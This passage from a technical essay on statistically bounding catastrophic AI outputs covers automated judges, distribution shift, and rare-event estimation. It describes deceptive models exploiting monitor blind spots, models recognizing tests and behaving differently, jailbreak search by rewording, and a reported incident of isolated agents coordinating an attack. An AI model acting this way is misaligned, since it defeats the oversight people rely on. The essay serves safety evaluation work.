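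People could look for missed catastrophes by reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If they read 3,000 and find none, the rule of three puts the rate of misses at no more than 0.1%, which still allows a million in a billion uses. The readers are in effect doing the judge's job, but they test far fewer outputs.

Developers can instead plant catastrophic outputs among the tests to measure how many the judge catches. If the judge flags all 300 planted cases, its recall on cases like these is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. If it flags only 40, the absence of other flagged outputs is weak evidence that the system produced no catastrophic ones during testing.

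But people can only plant cases of dangers they have thought of, and the system may produce other catastrophes. For some harms, such as a new pathogen, writing a realistic case would itself be dangerous, so developers use milder substitutes. They can get closer to the system's own behavior by steering the tested model toward harmful answers, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does to make rare outputs more common. People would then have to label those answers independently of the judge, and the steered model might still fail in different ways from the original.

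### False alarms

Suppose the judge wrongly gives a loss of 1 to one harmless output in 10,000. Even a system that never causes a catastrophe then has a flagged rate of 10⁻⁴. A million tests would produce about 100 flags, which limit that rate to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. A trillion tests would lower the limit to just above 10⁻⁴, and further tests would barely change it. Since r is at most 1, the limit on p is at least as high, so the tests cannot rule out 100,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

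CVaR has the same problem. At α = 0.001, the false alarms make up a tenth of the tail, so CVaR is at least 0.1 and αc is again at least 10⁻⁴.

If the developer knew the false-alarm rate f exactly, they could subtract it. The flagged rate is rp + f(1 − p), so

$$p=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-f}{r-f}$$

But to detect a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁸ this way, the developer would have to know f to within about 10⁻⁸. If f is 10⁻⁴, measuring it that precisely would take about a trillion outputs that people already know to be harmless.

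Having people read every flagged output works better. A million tests would produce about 100 flagged outputs. The 300 billion tests needed for a billion uses would produce 30 million, which would take one person about nine and a half years to read without a break, at ten seconds each. A team could do that, but readers can also make mistakes. If the judge flags 90% of catastrophes and the readers confirm 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%. Because the readers never see the outputs the judge passed, their review removes false alarms but can't find the catastrophes the judge missed.

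### How often language-model judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The labels cover answers from four open-weight models to 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The requests were sent directly or altered by one of four attacks meant to get past a model's refusals. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people labeled answers that scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

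People judged 1,437 of these answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts fit its remark that the least harmful labels were the most common.) Four other judges, tested on the same labeled answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges may do better on ordinary outputs, because one judge had already flagged every answer in this set, and such answers are probably harder to judge than usual.

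The study could not measure how often StrongREJECT passed harmful answers, which a developer would need to know to certify safety. Nobody labeled the answers it passed, because most were refusals or irrelevant text and labeling them would have used up the budget.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts an attack makes. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 variations of a request and kept the answer that a judge scored as most harmful. If the false-alarm rate were 10⁻⁴ and the attempts were independent, 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success even if the model never did anything harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks* also uses a StrongREJECT judge. Its cutoff of 0.75 is stricter, but false alarms may still account for some of the rare harmful outputs in its estimates.

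*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other sound, measured both kinds of error its automated judge made on 500 answers. People judged 186 answers unsafe, and the automated judge caught all but 3, for a recall of 98%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added harmless remarks on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The 3 misses contradict the paper's conclusion that its judge never underestimates risk. If the unsafe answers were a random sample of their kind, the true miss rate could be about 4%.

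Judges can also rate an answer as harmful when it only promises harmful help. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one judge gave an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1 to answers such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after them, even though it had been explicitly instructed to treat such answers as harmless.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found a much more reliable judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers from five models by other companies to differently worded versions of harmful requests. Its verdicts on whether an answer gave usable harmful content agreed closely with those of people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

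$$\kappa=\frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of flags.

The same study compared two automated judges, which agreed on 95.2% of answers but had a kappa of only 0.67. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement, because each judge flagged only about 8% of the answers. Each judge therefore flagged about 70% of the answers the other flagged. With rarer harms, two judges could agree on almost every output and still flag entirely different outputs.

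A recall of 98% would barely affect the limit on p. But these studies measured recall on known kinds of harmful request, and judges can do far worse when someone tries to deceive them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which optimized attacks made judges label every harmful output safe.

### What human labels can correct

Calibrating a judge against human labels, as Chen and colleagues do, usefully removes the judge's bias relative to the raters. But the guarantee then limits harm as the raters see it, so their mistakes remain. If the raters recognize only a share h of catastrophes, the limit on p becomes q/h, the same formula as before with human recall in place of the judge's.

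Averaging the ratings can hide a catastrophe that only a specialist would notice. The public toxicity data that Chen and colleagues describe have up to ten raters per comment. Suppose ten people rate a set of laboratory instructions, and only the one biologist recognizes a route to a pathogen. If she rates it 1 and the others rate it 0, the average loss is 0.1. In the running example, the CVaR certificate then allows about 380,000 such outputs in a billion uses, instead of the 38,000 it allows when the loss is 1. With one biologist among fifty raters, the loss would be 0.02. The certificate would not limit these outputs at all, because their loss is below the certified level of 0.038.

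The raters also need a definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters judged whether a model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so useless bomb instructions could count as fully harmful. That standard is sensible for studying refusals, but a developer who wants to limit actual damage needs raters who can tell whether the instructions would work.

More raters can reduce random disagreement, and specialists can correct some shared mistakes. Neither helps when the output lacks the information that would reveal the harm.

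### Harms that one output does not show

Some effects appear only later. A model might write a program that works correctly for a year before an attacker finds a security flaw in it. A judge who runs the program today sees no failure and gives it a loss of 0. The developer could wait a year before scoring the test, but by then users would have moved on to a newer model.

In other cases, the danger comes from several answers combined. Someone could ask ten ordinary chemistry questions and assemble the answers into instructions for a weapon. If each answer is harmless by itself, a judge who reads them separately can rate all ten correctly and still miss the catastrophe.

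Scoring whole conversations would catch some of these cases. A million answers in conversations of ten make 100,000 tests, so the limit per conversation is 3 × 10⁻⁵. A billion uses make 100 million conversations, so the limit still allows 3,000 catastrophes, the same number as when answers are scored separately. The tests would have to include realistic follow-up questions. *Estimating Tail Risks* covers only single questions but proposes a simulated user for longer conversations. Even then, scoring whole conversations would not help if a person spread the ten questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

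The effect of an action can also depend on things outside the text. A command that deletes a folder is harmless on a test computer but may be disastrous on a hospital's server. To score the command, the judge needs information about what the folder contains, who depends on it and whether a copy exists. A developer can run the command in a simulation, but then the loss reflects only what the simulation includes.

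Finally, a judge may not cover the relevant kind of harm. A toxicity classifier detects insults and threats, so it could score a politely worded recipe for a nerve agent near 0. General-purpose language models cover more kinds of harm, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit content such as violence.

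That study compared judges on six safety criteria and often got conflicting verdicts on the same input. It measured each judge's consistency with itself and with the others, without using correct answers. When judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but judges that agree could all be missing the same danger if the data they learned from left it out.

### A weaker model as catastrophe detector

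In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, set out two requirements for a judge of catastrophes, which they called a catastrophe detector. It should have a reasonable chance of catching anything that people would consider a catastrophe, and it should be possible to build a useful model that almost never triggers it. In the terms used above, recall must be well above zero for every kind of catastrophe, and false alarms must be very rare.

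The researchers did not know how to build such a detector. Their default plan was to have a weaker model that people trust examine each action that a stronger model proposes. They suggested four ways to make up for the difference in ability:

- The weaker model gets more time, so it can examine each part of the action in detail.
- It can question the stronger model about the purpose of each part and look for inconsistent answers.
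- It can run its own experiments to check those answers and look for side effects.
- It can flag any part that it doesn't understand.

Each of these could raise recall. The last would also produce false alarms, because a useful model will sometimes propose harmless actions that a weaker model does not understand.

Even a poor detector could be useful if it raised no false alarms. Suppose a deceptive model, one that pretends to be harmless, attempts a catastrophe once in 10,000 uses, and the detector catches one attempt in a thousand. The detector then flags the model once in ten million uses. A harmless model would almost never attempt a catastrophe, so the developer could tell the two apart if it could measure a rate that low. But if the detector also raised a false alarm once in 10,000 uses, the real detections would be too rare to notice among the false alarms.

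The plan fails if the detector has no chance of catching certain catastrophic actions and the stronger model knows which ones. A deceptive model could then choose only those actions. Its recall on planted cases might be 99%, but its recall on the actions that the model actually chose would be 0. This is worse than an ordinary blind spot, because the model would be selecting its outputs for the judge's mistakes. (A model could also behave well only while it is being tested, which is a separate problem.)

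ARC's researchers hoped to close this gap by examining the stronger model's internal computation. An action can look harmless because it is harmless or because the model selected it to look harmless. These two cases might leave different traces in the computation even if a judge could not tell the outputs apart. The researchers' method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would start with an explanation of why the model's outputs normally look good, then flag any output that looks good for a different reason.

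ARC has not produced a working version of mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent update by one of its researchers, lists it as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. The update also describes the choice of what to score as the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and the function has to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

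Most recent posts on ARC's website are about estimating a model's average behavior from its internal structure, and many study small networks with random weights. Better estimates would help a developer find out how often a model triggers a detector, but they would not improve the detector's recall.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still expects explanations of a model's behavior to help define better loss functions. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding the explanations is probably the harder problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also writes that even researchers optimistic about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior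 even after it is pointed out to them. Human review of flagged outputs would then fail too.

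## When deployment differs from testing

Even a perfect judge can score only the outputs that the tests produce. If no case is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing, the catastrophe probability p is at most w times as high in deployment, so a tail bound still holds in a weaker form. The bound doesn't cover requests that the tests could not have contained. Attackers look for such requests, and a model that recognizes tests can behave well in every test and badly in deployment.

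### Shifts of limited size

Let P be the distribution of cases in testing and D the distribution in deployment, and suppose that D makes no group of cases more than w times as likely as P does. With w = 1,000, a kind of request that made up one in a million tests can make up one in a thousand uses. Three limits follow:

1. Catastrophic cases are a group like any other, so p in deployment is at most w times p in testing.
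2. D multiplies the test probabilities by at most w, so by the reweighting formula for CVaR, the mean loss in deployment is at most the old CVaR at tail fraction 1/w.
3. CVaR in deployment allows a further reweighting of D by up to 1/α. Together, the two changes multiply P's probabilities by at most w/α, so the new CVaR at α is at most the old CVaR at α/w.

In symbols,

$$p_D\le w\,p_P,\qquad \mathbb{E}_D[Z]\le \mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{1/w}(Z),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}^{D}_{\alpha}(Z)\le \mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{\alpha/w}(Z)$$

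For w = 1,000, the running example's limit on p rises from 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.038, or 38 million catastrophes in a billion uses. By the second inequality, the mean loss after any thousandfold shift is also at most 0.038, because that was the limit on CVaR at α = 0.001. This guarantee is useful for everyday harms such as rudeness, and a limit on the ordinary mean would not provide it.

For a million tests, the third inequality is less helpful. With w = 10, the limit on CVaR at α = 0.001 rises from 0.038 to about 0.39. With w = 1,000, the inequality depends on the worst millionth of test outcomes, which contains one test on average, and the theorem gives no limit.

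Counting catastrophes directly gives a smaller upper limit, but it also grows a thousandfold, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.003. For a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a billion uses after a thousandfold shift, p in testing would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴, which would take 300 trillion clean tests to show. A shift toward easier requests would lower p, but a developer who knows only w has to allow for a shift that falls entirely on the catastrophic cases.

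Learning theorists often assume a limit of this kind. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes "σ-smooth" inputs for some of its results, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. If the reference is the test distribution, w = 1/σ. A proof can assume a value for σ, but a developer needs evidence for w from somewhere other than the test losses.

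### Requests missing from the tests

If a kind of request had zero probability in testing, no finite w covers it. This happens when a developer connects the model to a new tool, or when people ask about a chemical first made after the tests.

Suppose deployment draws from the test distribution with probability 1 − ε and from new kinds of request with probability ε. If a fraction r of the new requests lead to a catastrophe, then

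$$p_D=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_P+\varepsilon r\;\le\;p_P+\varepsilon$$

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the shift moves only a millionth of the total probability, but it can add 10⁻⁶ to p, or 1,000 more catastrophes per billion uses. This holds even if 300 billion clean tests had brought the original limit down to 10⁻¹¹. A limit near 10⁻⁹ therefore requires either an ε of about 10⁻⁹ or less, or separate evidence that r is low.

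Checking ε is as hard as checking p. A sample of a million deployment requests would contain one new request on average, and none 37% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁹ takes three billion deployment requests, three times as many as in the whole deployment in the example. Someone would also have to recognize a new kind of request when it appeared.

### Small changes in wording

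A model may respond differently when a familiar request is reworded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested this with StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. Grok-3, a language model from xAI, refused to rewrite four requests about biological hazards. It wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each of the other 309, with no attempt to trick the tested model. The study then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, using samples from a deliberately altered model.

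The estimates often changed by orders of magnitude. The table shows two randomly chosen requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobia.

| Model | Gender request, original | Gender request, riskiest rewrite | Xenophobia request, original | Xenophobia request, riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
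| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Rewording the gender request as a question about ways to belittle someone raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 300 million. By these estimates, if people sent each version a billion times, the original would have a 0.5% chance of producing even one harmful answer, while the reworded version would produce about 1.5 million.

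These figures are for the riskiest of 25 rewrites, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be somewhat too high. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the riskiest rewrites. The share rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

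The smallest estimates are much less certain. The study's direct checks used at most 10,000 answers per request, which cannot confirm a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹². If the true value for Phi-4 were 10⁻⁵, the output would be absent from a sample of 10,000 answers 90% of the time. The rewrite would then have raised the probability 150-fold instead of 300-million-fold.

A shift in wording can therefore matter even when the topics stay the same. Suppose one in 1,000 people who make the gender request uses the risky wording in testing, and one in ten does in deployment. The risky wording contributes 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate of harmful answers to this request in testing and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in deployment, so w is 100. If the tests contained only the original wording, w would be infinite.

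The study also used a random 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. Both groups came from the same distribution, so the result supports prediction from a representative sample but doesn't show that predictions stay accurate when the distribution shifts.

### Users who search for failures

The bounds discussed so far treat requests as random draws. An attacker instead keeps changing a request until the model complies, then reuses the version that worked. If one wording in a million gets past a model's refusals, an ordinary user's request has a one-in-a-million chance of using such a wording, but a script that tries a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

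The shift grows if the attacker publishes the successful wording. If 10,000 people copy it, it makes up 10⁻⁵ of a billion uses. If that exact wording had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in testing, it is now ten billion times as likely. The copied requests alone could add 10⁻⁵ to p.

Developers can prepare for deliberate attacks by hiring people to attack the model and counting each attacker's whole campaign as one test. If 300 independent attackers all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attackers below 1%, with 95% confidence. But if 1,000 later attackers each had a 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Later attackers may also have more time than the hired ones, and they can learn from each other's attempts.

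### Models that recognize tests

A model's own behavior can make the catastrophe rate p differ between testing and deployment. Suppose the model causes catastrophes at rate g when it sees strong enough signs of real use, and never otherwise. If a fraction t of test cases and a fraction d of real uses show such signs, then p is tg in testing and dg in deployment. The rate grows by a factor of d/t, which is 500 when t = 0.001 and d = 0.5. If no test case shows strong enough signs, t is 0 and the tests give no limit on the deployment rate.

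*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell evaluations from real use. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

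The models' values ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In each of the three proprietary model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did best. The exact values depend on the choice of transcripts. About 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written the answers, a factor unrelated to whether the use was real.

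A model that tells tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many errors, but it could act only in the clearest cases. Suppose the strength of the signs of real use follows two normal curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real uses, far enough apart to give that AUROC. A model that acts only when the signs are stronger than in all but one in a million tests would still act in about 0.13% of real uses. The factor d/t is then about 1,300. A million tests would have a 37% chance of missing this behavior, and a billion uses would contain about 1.3 million instances of it. Li and colleagues' scores, based on at most five answers, are too coarse to show whether real models could be this selective.

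A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily use that ability. Li and colleagues measured only what models can do when asked, and they treat this as an upper limit on what models do unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise treats detecting a test and changing behavior because of it as separate questions.

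Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a safety organization, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model may also represent the difference between testing and deployment internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of each of the six models studied to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

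There is also evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase those actions. Ordinary tests would make those models look safer than they are. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may misbehave if it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences.

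More realistic tests would help, but their realism may have a limit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model with information about how models are currently used could infer from such a task that it is probably being tested, even if the details are convincing.

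A harmful model could also pass testing without being able to tell tests from real use. If it caused a catastrophe at random once in ten million cases, a million tests would miss it 90% of the time, and a billion uses would contain about 100 catastrophes. The model can do this only because there are far more uses than tests. With 300 tests per use, a model that caused catastrophes rarely enough to get through testing would probably never cause one in deployment.

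### Reweighting the tests

If a developer knows how the mix of requests will change, they can correct for it by giving each test case x the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{D(x)}{P(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbb{E}_D[Z]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,Z]$$

where X is a random test case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) uses this correction for limits on a mean loss. *Prompt Risk Control* applies the same weights to the curve from which it calculates limits on CVaR and other tail measures. Chen and colleagues mention reweighting as a possible extension of their 2025 toxicity filter, whose guarantee holds only for prompts from the calibration distribution.

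Suppose requests about computer security make up 1% of a million tests but 10% of deployment. Each security test gets a weight of 10, and every other test gets a weight of about 0.91. If 2% of the security requests have a loss of 1 and all other losses are 0, the mean loss is 0.0002 in testing and 0.002 in deployment. The weighted mean of the test losses is also 0.002.

If no test produced a catastrophe, weighting the tests to match deployment leaves every loss at 0 and changes only the upper limit. After 10,000 security tests without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate for security requests is 3 × 10⁻⁴. Since these requests make up a tenth of all uses, they could contribute up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ to p, ten times the original limit for all requests. About 100,000 more security tests without a catastrophe would make the test mix match deployment and bring the overall limit back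 to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of losses for any given input x stays the same. A fixed language model meets this assumption if x includes everything that affects the output and its harm. If x is only the text of a command, the assumption can fail, because the damage also depends on the computer that runs the command. It also fails for a test-aware model if x leaves out the cues the model uses to recognize a test.

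Developers rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it without scoring any deployment outputs by training a classifier to tell test requests from deployment requests. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a request an 80% probability of coming from deployment, the request's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the classifier has few or no examples of rare requests to learn from. A kind of request with a probability of 10⁻⁷ has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million.

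*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for a known weight function, provided that every deployment case could also have appeared in calibration. Estimating the weights adds error that the guarantee does not cover. Very large weights also require larger samples. Capping them makes the estimate more stable but generally biases it. In simulations with known weights and 1,000 data points, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) found that only weighted methods remained conservative as the shift grew, but their estimates varied widely when the shift was strong.

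### Adjusting a filter during deployment

Reweighting needs a description of the shift in advance. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues instead adjusts a filter as losses come in, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses, including one an adversary chooses. As in their earlier method, the filter has a threshold λ, and the loss is that of the worst answer that passes.

The method uses the minimization formula for CVaR. In round t, it has a threshold λₜ for the filter and a trial threshold μₜ for the formula. Once the loss Lₜ is known, it computes

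$$\ell_t=\mu_t+\frac{(L_t-\mu_t)_+}{\alpha},\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma(\ell_t-c)$$

where c is the target and γ sets the size of the steps. The filter becomes stricter when ℓₜ is above the target and looser when it is below. A second update keeps the average of ℓₜ close to the lowest value that any fixed μ would have given, which is the CVaR of the losses so far.

The proof shows that λ cannot drift far. Each difference between ℓₜ and c moves λ, so if λ stays within a limited range, the differences must nearly cancel out over time. The average of ℓₜ is then close to c, and after T rounds

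$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(L_1,\ldots,L_T)\;\le\;c+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}$$

The constant C does not depend on how the data change. Similar methods that limit a mean loss have a gap that shrinks faster, as 1/T.

However, C grows roughly as 1/(4α²), so it is very large for small tails. At α = 0.15, the leading term of the gap is about 0.14 after 10,000 rounds, above the experiment's target of 0.1. At α = 0.001, the term is still about 7.9 after a billion rounds, so the theorem gives no useful limit for losses between 0 and 1.

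In the experiments, the method did better than these constants suggest. Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2-3B's answers to the same kind of prompts as before, again using Detoxify instead of human raters. One stream of answers stayed statistically the same, one became gradually more toxic, and one had sudden jumps. At α = 0.15, CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1 in all three, and the filter became stricter as toxicity increased.

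A fixed threshold from the 2025 method, calibrated on the first 1,000 cases, kept CVaR well below the target in these tests. It was therefore stricter than necessary, and adjustment made the filter less restrictive. The experiment does not show that adjustment prevented harm a fixed filter would have allowed.

Chen and colleagues also used the method to divide money between American stocks and government bonds, with daily data from 1991 to 2025. CVaR over 180-day windows stayed near the target on average but rose modestly during market shocks such as those in 2008 and 2020. An investor can recover from a few bad days, so limiting the long-run tail average is a sensible goal.

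### When one mistake is irreversible

A guarantee about realized losses allows some of them to be catastrophic. With α = 0.15 and c = 0.1, it permits 1.5% of rounds to have a loss of 1, or 15,000 rounds in a million. The filter would become stricter after each such loss, which does not help if the damage is permanent.

The update also loosens the filter during long periods without harm. With the experiments' step size of 0.05 and μ near 0, each round without harm raises λ by 0.005, so about 200 such rounds would move it across its full range. A loss of 1 lowers λ by about 0.33, which about 66 harmless rounds undo. This works well for common toxicity, but if a catastrophe occurs once in a hundred million uses, the filter will almost certainly be at its loosest setting when it happens.

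The method must also receive the loss from each round before it sets the next threshold. In the toxicity task, that means scoring every candidate that passes the filter, including those no user sees. When harm appears only later, the method may record a loss of 0 for millions of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues trace this problem to online learning's usual goal of bringing average regret per round to 0. Regret is the gap between a learner's performance and that of a good reference policy. This goal allows any number of costly mistakes as long as they become rare enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that catastrophe is impossible in the standard model, because rewards are bounded and the learner faces the same situations as the best policy, regardless of the learner's past actions.

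The average chance of catastrophe can approach 0 while the total chance approaches 1. Suppose the chance is 1/t in round t, starting with round 2. Over the first 1,000 rounds it averages about 0.65%, and the average keeps falling. But the probability of getting through all of them is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{1000}\left(1-\frac1t\right)=\frac{1}{1000}$$

Plaut and colleagues therefore use this product as the goal. Their learner never observes the chance of catastrophe, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

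The result changes if we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations with little loss of safety. Then, as the number of rounds grows, the learner's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls toward 0.

The second assumption concerns the mentor's advice, not the model's behavior, so the paraphrase experiment does not contradict it. If a mentor would refuse a request, refusing a reworded version should be about as safe. The guarantee is still only relative to the mentor, who may fail to recognize a danger.

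### Failures that occur together

Copies of one model share the same weights, so a request that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

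Clustering changes the risk even if p, the chance of a catastrophic failure per use, stays the same. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a billion independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, but the chance of more than ten is only about one in a hundred million. If failures always come in groups of 700, the chance of any failure drops to about 0.14%, but 700 would happen together. They could do far more damage than 700 separate failures if they overwhelm a single target.

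Dependence among the tests also weakens the evidence. Suppose a million tests run in 1,000 batches of 1,000 agents, and a failure in one agent spreads to its whole batch. The developer then has only 1,000 independent tests, and passing all of them bounds the failure rate at 0.3% of batches. At that rate, a billion uses in batches of the same size could include 3,000 failed batches, or 3 million catastrophic outputs. If the agents were independent, the bound would allow 3,000 such outputs.

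If the developer tests agents separately but lets them exchange messages in deployment, those messages are inputs that the tests never contained, and no finite w covers them. The developer would need to test whole groups of agents under deployment conditions. One advantage of shared weights is that a developer who notices a fault can stop or repair every copy at once, though this limits the damage only if someone notices before the failure has spread.

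## Estimating events too rare to sample

If the only evidence is the number of failures observed, a million clean tests cannot support a 95% upper limit on the catastrophe probability p below about 3 in a million. Some methods also use the probability a model gives to each word, the behavior of a less safe version of the model, or the activity inside the network. With n tests, these methods can produce figures far below 1/n, and in very small models researchers have compared some of these figures with true probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The figures are estimates, so they lack the guarantee of a 95% upper limit, which is too low at most 5% of the time. They can be far too low when the model fails in a way nobody expected.

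### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Because language models sample their words, a model that refuses a request once may comply when it is repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. For each request, it first collected one answer built from the most probable word at each step, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

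| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests rose from 5 to about 232, although errors by the automated judge may account for some of the increase. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

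If a model refuses a request 10,000 times in a row, its probability of giving a harmful answer could still be as high as about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The experiment took more than 15 million answers, so lowering that limit much further by sampling more would take a great deal of compute.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a distribution in which harmful ones are common, then corrects for the change with the same kind of weights that match tests to deployment. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a particular request, and Q(x) the probability that an altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer to this request is then

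$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the answer. Suppose a request has only three possible answers:

| Answer | P | Q | Weight if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.4 | – |
| First harmful answer | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

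Ten samples from the altered model might contain four refusals, four copies of the first harmful answer and two of the second. The harmful answers' weights add up to 4 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and dividing by ten gives 0.0001, which is the true value. Someone sampling from the original model would need 10,000 samples, on average, to see one harmful answer.

The ideal Q would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would be enough. Nobody can construct this Q directly, because calculating its probabilities requires knowing p.

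A poor choice of Q makes the weights vary enormously, especially for long answers. To get an answer's weight, we divide the original model's probability by the altered model's for each token (a word or part of a word), then multiply these ratios together. If the original model's probability is 10% lower than the altered model's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The altered model therefore has to be less safe than the original but otherwise very similar.

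The researchers built theirs in four steps:

1. They ran the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged its internal activations over each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with refusing.
2. They removed part of this direction from the activations while the model was writing, so that it refused less often.
3. They blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and let the original take over after the first few tokens. From then on, both models give each token the same probability, so the remaining tokens cancel out of the weight.
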